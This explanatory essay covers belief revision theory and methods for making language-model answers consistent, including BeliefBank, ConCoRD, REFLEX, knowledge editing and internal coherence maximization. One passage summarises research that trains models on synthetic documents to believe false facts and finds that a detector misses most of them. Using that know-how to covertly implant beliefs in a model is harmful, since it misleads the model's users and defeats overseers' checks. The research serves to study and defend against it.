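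The condition on "p and q" fits measurement badly. OPERA's final error budget lists twelve sources of error for the main analysis. If each independently has a 0.1% chance of hiding a large fault, the chance that at least one does is about 1.2%. Under entrenchment, the claim that all twelve are sound is at least as secure as the weakest of the twelve claims, so the ranking can't reflect that a calculation with twelve parts is more likely to contain a fault than a calculation with one. Ernest Adams's theorem does reflect this, because it adds up the uncertainties of the premises.

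AGM also leaves the ordering to the user. Someone who ranks the belief that the equipment worked above the light-speed limit will give up the limit and still satisfy every postulate. Ranking laws above facts is a sensible habit, but a law should have that rank only if enough measurements support it.

### Beliefs held for their own sake

A logically closed belief set also fails to distinguish beliefs with their own support from beliefs that merely follow from others. Anyone who believes Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* is also committed to "either Shakespeare or Dickens wrote *Hamlet*", but has no separate reason to believe it. A *belief base* lists only the beliefs a person holds independently. A person who gives up one of these also gives up whatever depended on it.

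The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with two people, Abe and Bob. Both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe has separate reasons for each belief. Bob infers the second from the first, because he believes that Ms Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. Their closed belief sets are identical. When they learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still expects Ms Smith to vote for it, while Bob now expects her not to.

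In the terms of the 1,000 statements, Abe has two anchors, and Bob has one anchor and a relation. The relation let Bob infer a second belief without checking it, and led him to correct that belief too when the anchor turned out to be false. A list of their conclusions wouldn't show what each had checked. People who edit a fact inside a language model face the same difficulty, because they have to know which of its other answers depended on the old fact.

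Contradictions are also easier to repair in a base. A closed set that contains a contradiction contains every sentence, so all inconsistent closed sets are identical and nobody can work out what to repair. The five OPERA sentences are inconsistent as a base, but a person can still inspect them one at a time.

### Getting back what was lost

The choice between bases and closed sets matters most for a postulate called *recovery*, which requires that if someone gives up p and later accepts it again, every original belief returns. Recovery is meant to stop contraction from removing too much. If I stop believing that I have a dollar in my pocket and then find it there, I should regain all the beliefs I started with.

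Sven Ove Hansson, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, gives counterexamples to recovery. In one, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend then says the book is a novel, so the reader gives up even the belief that Cleopatra had a child. Later a reliable source says that she did have a child. Recovery requires the reader to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter, although only the novel said so.

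The problem arises because the belief set is closed. Since it contained "she had a son", it also contained "if she had a child, she had a son". Recovery keeps this conditional when the belief that she had a child is given up, so restoring that belief also restores the belief that she had a son. Similarly, if a physicist believed that the neutrinos were 60 ns early, gave up the belief that they were early at all, and then learned from a better experiment that they were early by some unstated amount, recovery would restore the belief that they were 60 ns early.

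A belief base avoids this because the conditional was never in it. For closed sets, nobody has found a fully satisfactory way to drop recovery. One proposal, Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco's *severe withdrawal*, has the odd result that, given any two beliefs that aren't logical truths, at least one can't be given up without losing the other. If a scholar could stop believing that her car is outside and still believe that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, she couldn't give up the belief about Shakespeare without also losing the one about her car.

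### Refusing the new fact

The success postulate gives every new sentence priority over every old one. Booth, Fermé and colleagues note in *Credibility-Limited Revision Operators in Propositional Logic* that people can reasonably reject new information that isn't plausible enough. Several methods allow such rejection and would have treated the faster-than-light neutrino claim quite differently.

David Makinson's *screened revision* protects a set of core beliefs from removal and accepts new information only if it is consistent with them. A physicist whose core includes the light-speed limit therefore rejects OPERA's claim outright. *Credibility limited revision* (Hansson, Fermé and colleagues, 2001) uses a set of credible sentences instead. The person revises normally if the new sentence is in the set and changes nothing if it isn't.

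Both methods make the physicist either accept the claim or carry on as if OPERA had never reported it. Garapa's *Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions* adds a middle level, at which the person suspends judgement, neither accepting the new sentence nor continuing to believe its negation. *Selective revision* lets the physicist accept part of the information. Given the report "OPERA recorded early arrivals, and the neutrinos really were early", a physicist could accept the first half and not the second.

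Selective revision comes closest to what the physicists did. Nobody denied the records. Adam and colleagues reported the early arrival and wrote that they were deliberately not attempting a theoretical interpretation. In its September announcement, CERN called for independent measurements before anyone refuted the effect or treated it as established.

### Should a verified fact ever yield?

One argument against letting a rule overrule a fact is that a single real exception makes a general rule false, so a rule that can overrule the facts can't be tested. Under screened revision, a false belief in the core would stay there whatever anyone measured. NELL's early mistake about Los Angeles County persisted in much the same way. Well-supported rules in physics have also turned out to be false. Until 1957 most physicists believed that the laws of nature never distinguish left from right. Then two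 experiments with different equipment found that some particle decays do, and physicists gave the rule up within weeks.

Defenders of the success postulate can also say that critics misread AGM. The theory describes what else must change once we believe a report, not how to decide whether to believe it, so success never applied to someone who doubted the OPERA result. This is a fair defence of the postulate, but it leaves the hard part of the problem, deciding whether to believe the report, outside the theory.

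On the other hand, a verified fact is never certain. OPERA inferred its 60 ns figure from a survey, two sets of clocks, several cables and a statistical fit, and the figure counted as a fact only because the team trusted all of these. The rule that nothing travels faster than light was also a conclusion from measurements, but from far more of them, made with unrelated equipment. The choice between the two should depend on how much independent evidence supports each, which the labels "fact" and "rule" obscure.

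Much of the dispute goes away if the anchor is the reading and not its interpretation. Sentence 1 never had to be given up, and OPERA's records still show what they showed in 2011. The error was in sentence 2, which relates the clock underground to the time on the surface, and everyone who framed the choice as one between the neutrinos and Einstein left it out. But a reading that commits us to nothing about the world can't correct any belief about the world. A useful anchor has to make a claim that goes beyond the record, and that claim can be wrong.

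### Weighing a real effect against a hidden fault

Probability theory gives a way to choose between the fact and the rule without treating either as beyond revision. Suppose, using figures invented for illustration, that before the experiment the chance of a real effect of this size was one in a million (10^-6), and the chance of an unnoticed fault that would produce the same reading was one in a thousand (10^-3). Both would lead to the reading OPERA obtained, so the reading doesn't change their relative odds, and a fault is still 1,000 times as likely as a real effect.

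Six standard deviations make chance an implausible explanation, but a loose cable shifts every neutrino's measured timing equally, so collecting more neutrinos only measures the fault more precisely. Anyone who treated the 1 ns allowance for the fibre as the standard deviation of a random error would have considered a 73 ns mistake impossible and would have had to accept that the neutrinos were faster than light. The calculation works only if it includes a separate probability for something nobody has thought of.

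Bayesian reasoning has its own version of success, because whatever a person updates on gets a probability of one. Here the physicist updates on the reading. Had the physicist updated on "the neutrinos travelled faster than light" instead, any prior above zero for that claim would have risen to one. A prior of zero for the real effect would function like Makinson's protected core, and no later evidence could raise it.

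Independent repetition changes the ranking. If a second experiment with its own equipment had also found 60 ns, explaining both results as errors would have required two unrelated faults of the same size. The probability of that is 10^-3 × 10^-3, or one in a million, the same as the prior for a real effect.

| What happens next | Odds of a fault to a real effect |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond OPERA's first result | 1,000 to 1 |
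| OPERA finds the same with the same faulty equipment | 1,000 to 1 |
| One independent experiment also finds 60 ns | 1 to 1 |
| Two independent experiments also find 60 ns | 1 to 1,000 |
| One independent experiment finds the speed of light | 1,000,000 to 1 |

The second row assumes that any fault would be in the equipment. If a fault in matching neutrinos to protons had been equally likely, the short-pulse test would have cut the odds in favour of a fault to 500 to 1. The third row is sensitive to whether the same fault could affect both experiments. If a tenth of the possible faults would have done so, a second result of 60 ns would leave the odds at about 100 to 1.

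The last row of the table describes what happened. ICARUS, another detector at Gran Sasso with its own timing system, had detected seven neutrinos from the same short pulses. Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector*, found that they arrived 0.3 ns earlier than light would have, with errors of 4.9 and 9.0 ns. A real effect of 60 ns would have been almost six standard deviations from that result. This result has a factor of only 1,000 in the table because ICARUS might also have had a fault that happened to hide a real effect. In May 2012 it detected 25 more neutrinos, and *Precision measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (2012) reports a difference of 0.10 ns, with errors of 0.67 and 2.39 ns. By June, according to CERN, four experiments at Gran Sasso, including OPERA, had measured neutrino speeds consistent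 with that of light.

None of this identified the faulty part, and a sceptic who blamed the equipment only because light speed is a limit would have been assuming the rule in order to defend it. *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up* (2012) describes a test that needed neither the beam from CERN nor the rule. Some cosmic-ray particles called muons travel almost horizontally through the mountain and cross both OPERA and a neighbouring detector, LVD, about 160 metres away. The difference between the two detectors' time stamps should stay constant. The teams compared the time stamps of 306 such muons from about 1,200 days of data and found that OPERA's clock had shifted between 2008 and 2011 by about the amount of the anomaly.

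The cable had therefore been loose for about three years before the team found it, and the team kept looking because the result was so hard to believe. A fault of 5 ns would have passed as ordinary error. A fault that cancelled a real effect would have given exactly the expected speed, and probably nobody would have checked the cable. Using a trusted rule to catch bad measurements therefore introduces a bias, because measurements that agree with the rule get less scrutiny. OPERA guarded against part of this bias by analysing its data blind, so that the team couldn't steer its choices towards a preferred result. Routine checks such as the muon comparison guard against more of it, if people also run them when the results look right.

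## BeliefBank: correcting a language model's answers with a constraint solver

Physicists had months to decide which of the five OPERA sentences to give up, but a program that has to reconcile thousands of sentences needs a mechanical rule. One simple rule is to give up whatever carries the smallest penalty. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord et al., 2021) applied this rule to the answers of a language model called Macaw.

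Macaw answered yes-or-no questions and gave a confidence for each answer. It accepted about 98% of the true statements in the team's test, but it also accepted so many false ones that only about 54% of its yes answers were right. For instance, it agreed that a poodle is a bathroom. Current models rarely make mistakes this crude, and BeliefBank is now mainly of interest as an early attempt to correct a model's answers from outside the model.

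The system leaves Macaw unchanged and adds a memory and a solver. The memory stores each answer as a *belief*, weighted by the model's confidence, and weighted rules link the beliefs. Changing an answer adds a penalty equal to its weight, and so does breaking a rule. The solver searches for the assignment of true or false to each belief that gives the lowest total penalty, a problem called *weighted MaxSAT*. That assignment is also the most probable one in a Markov logic network with the same weights.

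### Four beliefs about a swallow

Suppose a model answers yes to four statements about a swallow, with the confidence shown in parentheses: it is a bird (0.6), it is a fish (0.7), it has wings (0.7) and it has gills (0.4). Three weighted rules apply: nothing is both a bird and a fish (1.5), anything with wings is a bird (0.8), and anything with gills is a fish (0.8). The last two have lower weights because they have exceptions, such as bats and tadpoles.

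Four beliefs have 16 possible assignments. The table gives the penalty for each of the five best, first with these confidences and then with the model more confident about the fish.

| Answers changed to "no" | Rule still broken | Cost if fish is 0.7 | Cost if fish is 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not both bird and fish | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Fish | Gills imply fish | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| Fish and gills | None | 1.1 | 1.35 |
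| Bird | Wings imply bird | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Bird and wings | None | 1.3 | 1.3 |

With the original confidences, the solver rejects the answers that the animal is a fish and that it has gills, and all four answers are right. The model was more confident that the animal is a fish than that it is a bird, but having wings supports being a bird more strongly than having gills supports being a fish.

If the model is 0.95 confident in the fish claim, the change with the smallest penalty is to reject the bird and wings claims. The solver then reduces the number of right answers from two out of four to none. The result obeys every rule, so nothing signals the error.

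Verifying one fact prevents this. If someone confirms that a swallow is a bird, that belief becomes a hard constraint, which eliminates the last two rows. The solver then rejects the claims that a swallow is a fish and has gills, and all four answers are right. Verifying that a swallow has wings also works, but narrowly, because rejecting the fish and gills claims carries a penalty of 1.35, while rejecting the bird claim alone carries a penalty of 1.4. If the person wrongly records that a swallow is not a bird, the solver gets all four answers wrong even with the original confidences, again without breaking a rule.

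Wrong rules can also override correct beliefs. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat. But BeliefBank had weak rules that ran backwards, for example from having a tail to being a particular animal that has one. Several of these rules led from beliefs like "rats catch mice" to the conclusion that rats are cats. Together they outweighed a strong rule against that conclusion, and the solver changed the answer. This error at least came from wrong rules, which someone could have looked for.

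### Solver and feedback

The test had 12,525 statements about 85 animals and plants, and 2,612 rules. The team took 1,836 of the rules, such as "a dog has a tail", from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts. The other 776 rules made 388 pairs of categories mutually exclusive, with one rule for each direction. The team asked the questions in ten batches and ran the solver after each.

Kassner and colleagues also tried *feedback*, in which the system shows the model three stored beliefs about the same animal before asking a new question. The system gives priority to beliefs that the new answer might contradict. Macaw answered yes when the team asked whether a swallow has gills, but no when they included the stored belief that a swallow is not a fish.

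The table gives the final scores. Accuracy is F1, and consistency is the share of applicable rules that the answers satisfy. A rule applies if the system accepts its condition.

| | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| Feedback | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| Solver | 85.8 | 96.0 |
| Both | 86.6 | 97.0 |

Part of the solver's gain in accuracy may come from how the team made the answer key. People labelled only the statements that no other statement implied, and the team used the rules to work out the rest. The solver and the answer key therefore shared any mistakes in the rules.

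BeliefBank didn't train the model on labelled answers, but it did use 1,072 labelled facts about seven other subjects to set the weight of the rules relative to the model's confidence. In a brief extra test, a person corrected every wrong belief in the memory after the first batch, an average of six. Final accuracy and consistency each rose by 2 points beyond the direct effect of the corrections, so the corrections slightly improved other beliefs too.

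### When the rules are guesses too

People can collect rules about animals and plants, but not about everything a model might answer. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces ConCoRD, a system that uses a second model to estimate whether one answer implies or contradicts another. ConCoRD discards low-confidence estimates and passes the rest to a MaxSAT solver.

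On BeliefBank's questions, the guessed relations improved accuracy more than the original rules did. With the smaller of two versions of Macaw, accuracy rose from 83.1 to 91.4 with the guessed relations and to 86.2 with the original rules. Consistency was slightly higher with the original rules, 93.4 compared with 92.0, but it is measured against those same rules. The starting accuracy was much higher than in the first BeliefBank test, so these results aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

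In *Language Models with Rationality*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) had the model generate its own reasons. For each possible answer to a multiple-choice question, their system, REFLEX, prompts the model for statements that would together imply that answer. It then checks whether the model rates each statement as true and the inference as valid, and repeats the process for the new statements. A typical question produces more than 350 statements and 80 constraints, which a solver reconciles.

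| System and test | Accuracy before and after | Consistency before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ConCoRD, smaller Macaw | 83.1 → 91.4 | 83.5 → 92.0 |
| ConCoRD, larger Macaw | 85.5 → 93.1 | 87.1 → 94.7 |
| REFLEX, EntailmentBank | 79.4 → 79.9 | 87.0 → 96.1 |
| REFLEX, OBQA | 74.0 → 75.0 | 88.2 → 95.9 |
| REFLEX, QuaRTz | 80.2 → 80.0 | 85.7 → 96.6 |

BeliefBank's solver raised consistency by 23.5 points and accuracy by 16.5. ConCoRD raised consistency and accuracy about equally. REFLEX raised consistency by 8 to 11 points but left accuracy almost unchanged.

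The most likely reason is that the relations came from different sources. BeliefBank's came from people, and ConCoRD's came from a model trained on inference examples labelled by people, so both brought in outside information. REFLEX could only make one model's outputs consistent with one another. The comparison is imperfect, though, because REFLEX used different questions, and its accuracy score covers only the final answers, while its consistency score covers hundreds of supporting statements.

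REFLEX also produced real cases of the swallow problem. The model assigned high confidence to the claims that river deltas are reservoirs and that a reservoir could always provide fresh water, so the solver changed its correct answer about deltas to a wrong one. Kassner and colleagues examined 50 of the system's wrong answers. About 30% involved false beliefs that the solver had failed to correct, and in another 30% the system lacked a rule that would have supported the right answer. About 10% involved a bad rule. In one example, the model inferred that some people don't mind not breathing for an hour, because some people don't mind not moving for an hour and breathing is a kind of movement.

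ConCoRD can also accept a verified fact. In one test, Mitchell and colleagues gave it a sentence from a reference text with each question and fixed that sentence as true. Such a sentence helps only if the inference model detects what it implies. With the largest model, the score for overlap with the correct answer rose from 33.2 to 35.1, although always picking the best of the model's four candidate answers would have scored 42.3.

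### Does a new fact spread by itself?

All three systems use an outside program to work out the consequences of a fact. They would need that program less if adding a fact to a model also brought the model's related answers into line with it.

*Knowledge editing* methods change a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a particular question, such as which team Lionel Messi plays for. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested whether related answers, such as the league he plays in, also changed, and whether answers that should stay the same did. They counted only edits that had worked and questions that the model could answer before the edit.

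Three editing methods averaged between 38% and 66% on these tests, depending on the model. On GPT-2, an early language model, they got only 27% to 39% of the logical consequences right. Writing the new fact in the prompt worked better than editing the weights, by 29 points on LLaMA. With either approach, in at least 68% of the failures the team examined, the model gave a wrong or irrelevant answer or declined to answer, rather than keeping its old answer. *ChainEdit* (2025) targets this weakness by using logical rules to carry an edit to related facts.

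Sometimes nobody can say what the right consequences of a new fact are. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) give the example of learning that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. They also question why a few training steps towards one new output should make a model revise its other beliefs, since its original training never required it to revise anything.

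To measure the problem exactly, they trained a small model from scratch on sentences about 100,000 facts in an artificial world. Some facts depended on others, as people's likely occupation did on their education, and a Bayesian calculation gave the correct probabilities after each edit. The edited model always gave the new answer to the edited question, but its accuracy was 1% on related facts whose most likely answer should have changed. When an edit changed which university a person had attended, for example, the model didn't update her likely occupation. A larger model might do better, but this one had learned more than 90% of the facts.

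### Writing out the consequences first

Training can spread a fact to its consequences if those are worked out beforehand. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) has the model work them out itself. Given seed statements, the model generates others that they imply or contradict. The method then selects the most probable consistent set and trains the model on it. If the seeds are verified, the method fixes them as true and discards anything inconsistent with them.

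After ordinary training on ten new facts, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model correctly answered 0.7% of questions about their combined consequences, compared with 41.7% after the best version of deductive closure training. With 1,000 new facts, the figures were 4.1% and 15.4%. The method also helped with reversed facts. After ordinary training on who a celebrity's parent is, the model named the parent's child 2.2% of the time, compared with 48.3% after deductive closure training. On two other sets of reversed facts, accuracy stayed below 16%.

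Verified facts made less difference when the aim was to judge claims in general. Prompting alone gave 71.7% accuracy. Closure training from 20 labelled claims gave 80.6%, but using unlabelled seed claims that the model had written itself gave 83.5%. Combining the two gave 84.9%, within the margin of error of the version without labels. Removing the step that selects a consistent set of claims lowered the accuracy of the version without labels to 77.5%, so consistency did help here. But Akyürek and colleagues warn that the method could also train a model on a consistent set of falsehoods.

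Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how well language models adopt false facts through training. For each of 24 false facts, they described in detail a world where it was true, had a language model write 40,000 documents set in that world, and trained another model on those documents along with ordinary web text. One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The tests included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, and the trained models generally used the false facts in tasks like these. Some of the implications had been worked out before training, because the documents spelled them out.

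Models that read a false fact only in the prompt also used it, but often abandoned it when another model argued against it. The trained models mostly stuck to the false fact, and up to about 1,200 tokens of extra reasoning (a token is a word or part of one) made little difference. The exceptions were false facts that contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to find errors in a text that stated it.

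The team then looked for signs of the false facts in a smaller model's internal activity. Their detector missed all the false facts about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. So if someone puts wrong "verified" facts into a model this way, the most plausible ones will be the hardest to find.

This method needs a new training run for each set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a single model to treat any fact inside a special tag in its prompt as something it already knew. They counted a success if the model acted on the fact without mentioning the tag. On simple questions about facts it had not been trained on, the success rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. When challenged, the model abandoned these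 facts more readily than a model trained on documents about one of them. But it remained better at telling real things from invented ones, an ability that training on a single false fact had damaged.

### Mistakes in view

A model's earlier answers are also part of its prompt, and wrong ones can cause further mistakes. In BeliefBank, Macaw wrongly answered early on that a poodle is not a mammal, and feedback repeating that answer led it to change its correct answer that a poodle is a dog.

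*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect with a simple task. The researchers gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. If errors were independent, as in the example of 100 links in a row, a model with probability p of being right at each step would complete about ln(s)/ln(p) steps without a mistake with probability s. At 99% per step, it would have a 50% chance of completing 69 steps.

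Models that answered without first reasoning in writing did worse than this formula predicts, because their accuracy fell as the task went on. To find out why, the team replaced the earlier answers in the conversation with answers containing a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose, even for very large models such as DeepSeek-V3, which were nearly perfect after an error-free history.

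This means one mistake can lead to others. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of error at each step until its first mistake and a 10% chance at each step afterwards. The chance of getting all 100 steps right is still 37%, because the error rate stays at 1% until the first mistake. But the expected number of wrong steps is 4.3, compared with 1 if the rate had stayed at 1% throughout. Calculations that assume independent errors, such as the earlier ones for long chains of relations, would not account for this clustering. Catching the first mistake also helps more than catching a later one, because it can prevent the others.

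The effect disappeared in the Qwen3 models when they reasoned before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every previous answer was wrong, and they didn't refer back to those answers in their written reasoning. For models that answered directly, asking them to check their own work helped only partly, while removing the earlier turns reduced the problem. Removing those turns also discards correct answers the model could have used, so a system that relies on feedback might do better to keep only checked answers.

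## Internal coherence maximization: labels chosen for how well they fit together

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced *internal coherence maximization* (ICM) for tasks that people can't judge reliably. BeliefBank took its rules from people, while REFLEX let a model supply its own and barely improved accuracy. Like REFLEX, ICM relies on a single model's judgment. It uses no verified answers, but in its first tests it performed nearly as well as training on correct ones.

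ICM starts with a pretrained language model, which has learned to predict text but hasn't had further training as an assistant. The aim is to label a few thousand claims true or false, such as "this solution to the maths problem is correct", and then train the model on those labels. The program looks for the set of labels with the highest score:

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions.

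To measure *mutual predictability*, the program hides one label, shows the model all the other claims with their labels, and records the probability the model gives to the hidden one. It repeats this for every claim and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities. The constant α, which starts at 50, sets the balance between the two parts of the score. Simple rules determine what counts as a contradiction. Two different answers to a maths problem can't both be right, and if response A is better than response B, B can't be better than A.

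Without these rules, giving every claim the same label might score best. Suppose there are 100 claims in 50 opposite pairs, and the model predicts each label with 90% probability when all the labels are right. The score, which is the sum of the natural logarithms of these probabilities, is −10.5. If every label is "true", the model predicts each label from 99 other claims marked true, and might give "true" a 99% probability. The score is then −1.0, which is better even though the labels are worthless. But those labels break the rule in all 50 pairs.

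The rules can't rule out a complete reversal, since swapping the labels in every pair still leaves one true and one false. To rule it out, the model uses what it has learned about the meaning of the words. In an example from Wen and colleagues, the claims include "honesty is more harmless than lying" and its opposite. Either claim can be labelled true and the other false without breaking the rule, but a model trained on a great deal of human writing assigns a higher probability to the labelling that makes the first claim true. Pretraining therefore provides the information needed to choose between the two labellings, which for the 1,000 statements came from a checked fact.

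Finding the best set of labels is infeasible for more than about a thousand claims, so the program improves the labels step by step:

1. It gives random labels to about eight claims and repairs any contradictions.
2. It picks a claim, which may already have a label, and gives it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the consistent combinations for that pair and keeps the one with the best score.
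4. It keeps the changes if the overall score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes keeps them anyway, but less often for large drops and as the search goes on.

A correct new label may contradict several wrong ones already in place, but it can still overturn them because the program repairs contradictions before comparing scores. The search can also change the starting labels, and accuracy dropped only moderately even when Wen and colleagues made all of them wrong.

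### Results with and without correct labels

The table gives the models' accuracy on new examples after they learned from different kinds of labels. The models were versions of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. GPT-4o is an older OpenAI model.

| Task | ICM's labels | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: is this solution to a school maths problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% |
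| TruthfulQA: is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% |
| Alpaca: which response is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% |
| Gender: which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% |

The reference labels are the correct answers, except for Alpaca, where each label came from one person and the test used the majority view of four people. On the gender task, five hired annotators were right only about 60% of the time, so ICM drew out an ability in the model that the annotators lacked.

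Wen and colleagues also randomly corrupted correct labels until they were only as accurate as ICM's. Models did worse with the corrupted labels than with ICM's, probably because ICM's mistakes fit the model's own understanding of the task. This fit helps accuracy on these tests but also makes the mistakes harder to notice. NELL's errors, too, were most persistent when they supported one another.

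The team then used a faster version of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. ICM labelled 5,000 comparisons between responses, and the team used them to train a reward model, which scores responses during further training. The resulting assistant scored about the same on average as one trained with high-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code.

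ICM failed when the right answer depended on a preference that the model could not infer. In one test, exactly one poem in each pair mentioned the sun, and that poem counted as better. The model was told only to choose the better poem, and ICM did no better than chance. Agreement among the labels could not reveal this preference, but a person could have stated it in a sentence or shown it with a few examples.

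### Simpler methods and a leak

Much of the improvement doesn't require ICM. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared ICM with simpler methods on the same tasks. On three of them, putting a few examples with random labels in the prompt closed 53% to 93% of the performance gap between asking the model directly and showing it many correct labels. Random labels contain no information about the answers, so the examples must have helped by showing the model what kind of task it was doing.

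The best simple method was *bootstrapping* with consistency checks. The model labels some examples, the program removes contradictions, and the results go into the prompt for the next batch. Two rounds closed 83% to 100% of the gap. Fine-tuning on labels made this way closed 91% to 99% of the corresponding gap for trained models.

The comparison also revealed a problem with the TruthfulQA result. The program had used the correct labels to group answers, so two answers to the same question had to share a label if both were false. For example, London, Rome and Moscow are all wrong answers to a question about the biggest city in Europe that isn't a national capital. The model had to label all three true or all three false, so if it identified one as wrong, it labeled the other two correctly as well. The method was supposed to use no verified facts, but this grouping supplied some, so the 90.9%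 overstates what ICM can do without them.

Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM, even with the original program and settings. On Alpaca, label accuracy reached about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the program had finished 256 examples. Someone with the correct answers could have stopped the search when accuracy peaked, but ICM is meant for cases where nobody has them.

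With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, correct labels raised accuracy by about ten points, while the simple methods mostly gained nothing or fell to near chance. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that larger training runs add something new to a model, whereas these methods only draw out what it already contains. They didn't test ICM on the larger training set.

### Coherence as a short description

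Qiu and colleagues make precise the idea that pretraining supplies the missing information. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the pretrained model assigns to the whole set. With the sign reversed, this is the number of bits needed to describe the answers to someone who has the same model, so more coherent answers have shorter descriptions. For example, a set with probability 1/1,024 takes ten bits.

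In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% put mustard or something else on burgers and ketchup or something else on fries, with 17.5% choosing each of the four combinations. Mustard is more popular than mayonnaise on burgers, at 35% to 30%, and ketchup leads mayonnaise on fries by the same margin. Yet mayonnaise for both is the most coherent pair of answers, taking 1.74 bits to encode, compared with 2.51 for mustard and ketchup. Maximizing coherence can therefore select answers that would lose if we considered each question separately.

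ICM's score differs slightly because it predicts each answer from all the others. Anyone who puts mayonnaise on one food puts it on both, so each answer can be predicted with certainty from the other. This would still be true if only one person in a thousand ate this way, although describing the two answers would then take ten bits. In principle, mutual predictability can give a high score to a set of beliefs that imply one another but that hardly anyone holds.

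Even a short description can be false. Qiu and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, to search for coherent answers to twelve scientific questions and four emotional ones. Over many rounds, the scientific answers took on the style of the emotional ones, until one described photosynthesis as "A sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". They describe the setup as lightly cherry-picked, but the result shows that the search can spread whatever the answers have in common, including a style.

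Qiu and colleagues respond to the worry about coherent falsehoods by arguing that, after pretraining, most of them take many bits to describe. They say that the truth doesn't have to be the model's most probable answer to every question, as long as it takes fewer bits than an average set of answers drawn from the model. But this condition doesn't guarantee that a search for coherence will find the truth. Suppose the model gives 60% probability to a consistent set of popular misconceptions, 10% to the truth, and spreads the rest evenly over a million other sets. The truth takes 3.3 bits and the average draw about 7.3, so the condition holds. The misconceptions take only 0.7 bits, so the search will select them, and a better search will do so more reliably. One verified answer on which the two sets disagree would rule out the misconceptions.

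### How many labels guarantee 90% accuracy

Qiu and colleagues also calculated how many verified answers would be enough. Their method chooses the set of answers that matches the largest share of N labels, after subtracting a penalty that grows with the length of its description. If the labels are right and cover randomly chosen questions, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

accuracy ≥ 1 − √((2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N).

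Here G is twice the number of bits needed to describe the truth, plus 1.44. For 90% accuracy with δ = 0.05, the square root has to be 0.1, so N must be 100 × (2G + 8.64). If describing the truth takes 10 bits, G is 21.44 and N is about 5,150 labels, rising to about 41,150 labels for 100 bits.

These numbers are sufficient but far from necessary. The formula gives about 1,150 labels even when the truth takes zero bits to encode, meaning the model already assigns it probability 1 and no labels are needed.

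A simple counting argument gives much lower numbers. Suppose we choose the set of answers with the shortest description that agrees with every label. If the true set takes ten bits to describe, at most 1,024 sets have descriptions that short, because each has a probability of at least 1/1,024 and the probabilities can't add up to more than one. A set that is wrong on more than 10% of questions agrees with the labels on N randomly chosen questions with probability below 0.9^N. With 95 labels, the chance that any of the 1,023 other sets is wrong that often and still agrees with every label is below 5%.

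| Bits needed to describe the truth | Labels required by the formula | Labels required by counting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,150 | 0 |
| 1 | 1,550 | 29 |
| 10 | 5,150 | 95 |
| 100 | 41,150 | 687 |

The formula is looser because it also covers sets of answers that disagree with some of the labels. This helps in practice because a rule that requires agreement with every label rejects the true answers if one label is wrong, while a method that weighs the match against the length can still choose them. The guarantee, however, assumes that every label is right.

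In both columns, structure can reduce the number of labels needed. Specifying which of a thousand unrelated statements are true takes 1,000 bits if each is as likely to be true as false. In the opening example, the "same" and "opposite" relations leave two possible assignments, so specifying the true one takes one bit. Each bit that relations or pretraining save reduces the number of labels by 400 in the formula and by about seven in the counting argument. A single label was enough in the opening example because the rival assignment was wrong about everything. The figure of 29 in the table allows for a rival that is wrong on only slightly more than a tenth of the questions.

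A model can also save bits by predicting the answers correctly. If it gives the right answer to each of 1,000 unrelated questions a probability of 99%, encoding all the right answers takes 14.5 bits. If it is confidently wrong, encoding them takes more bits, and correcting the model takes more labels.

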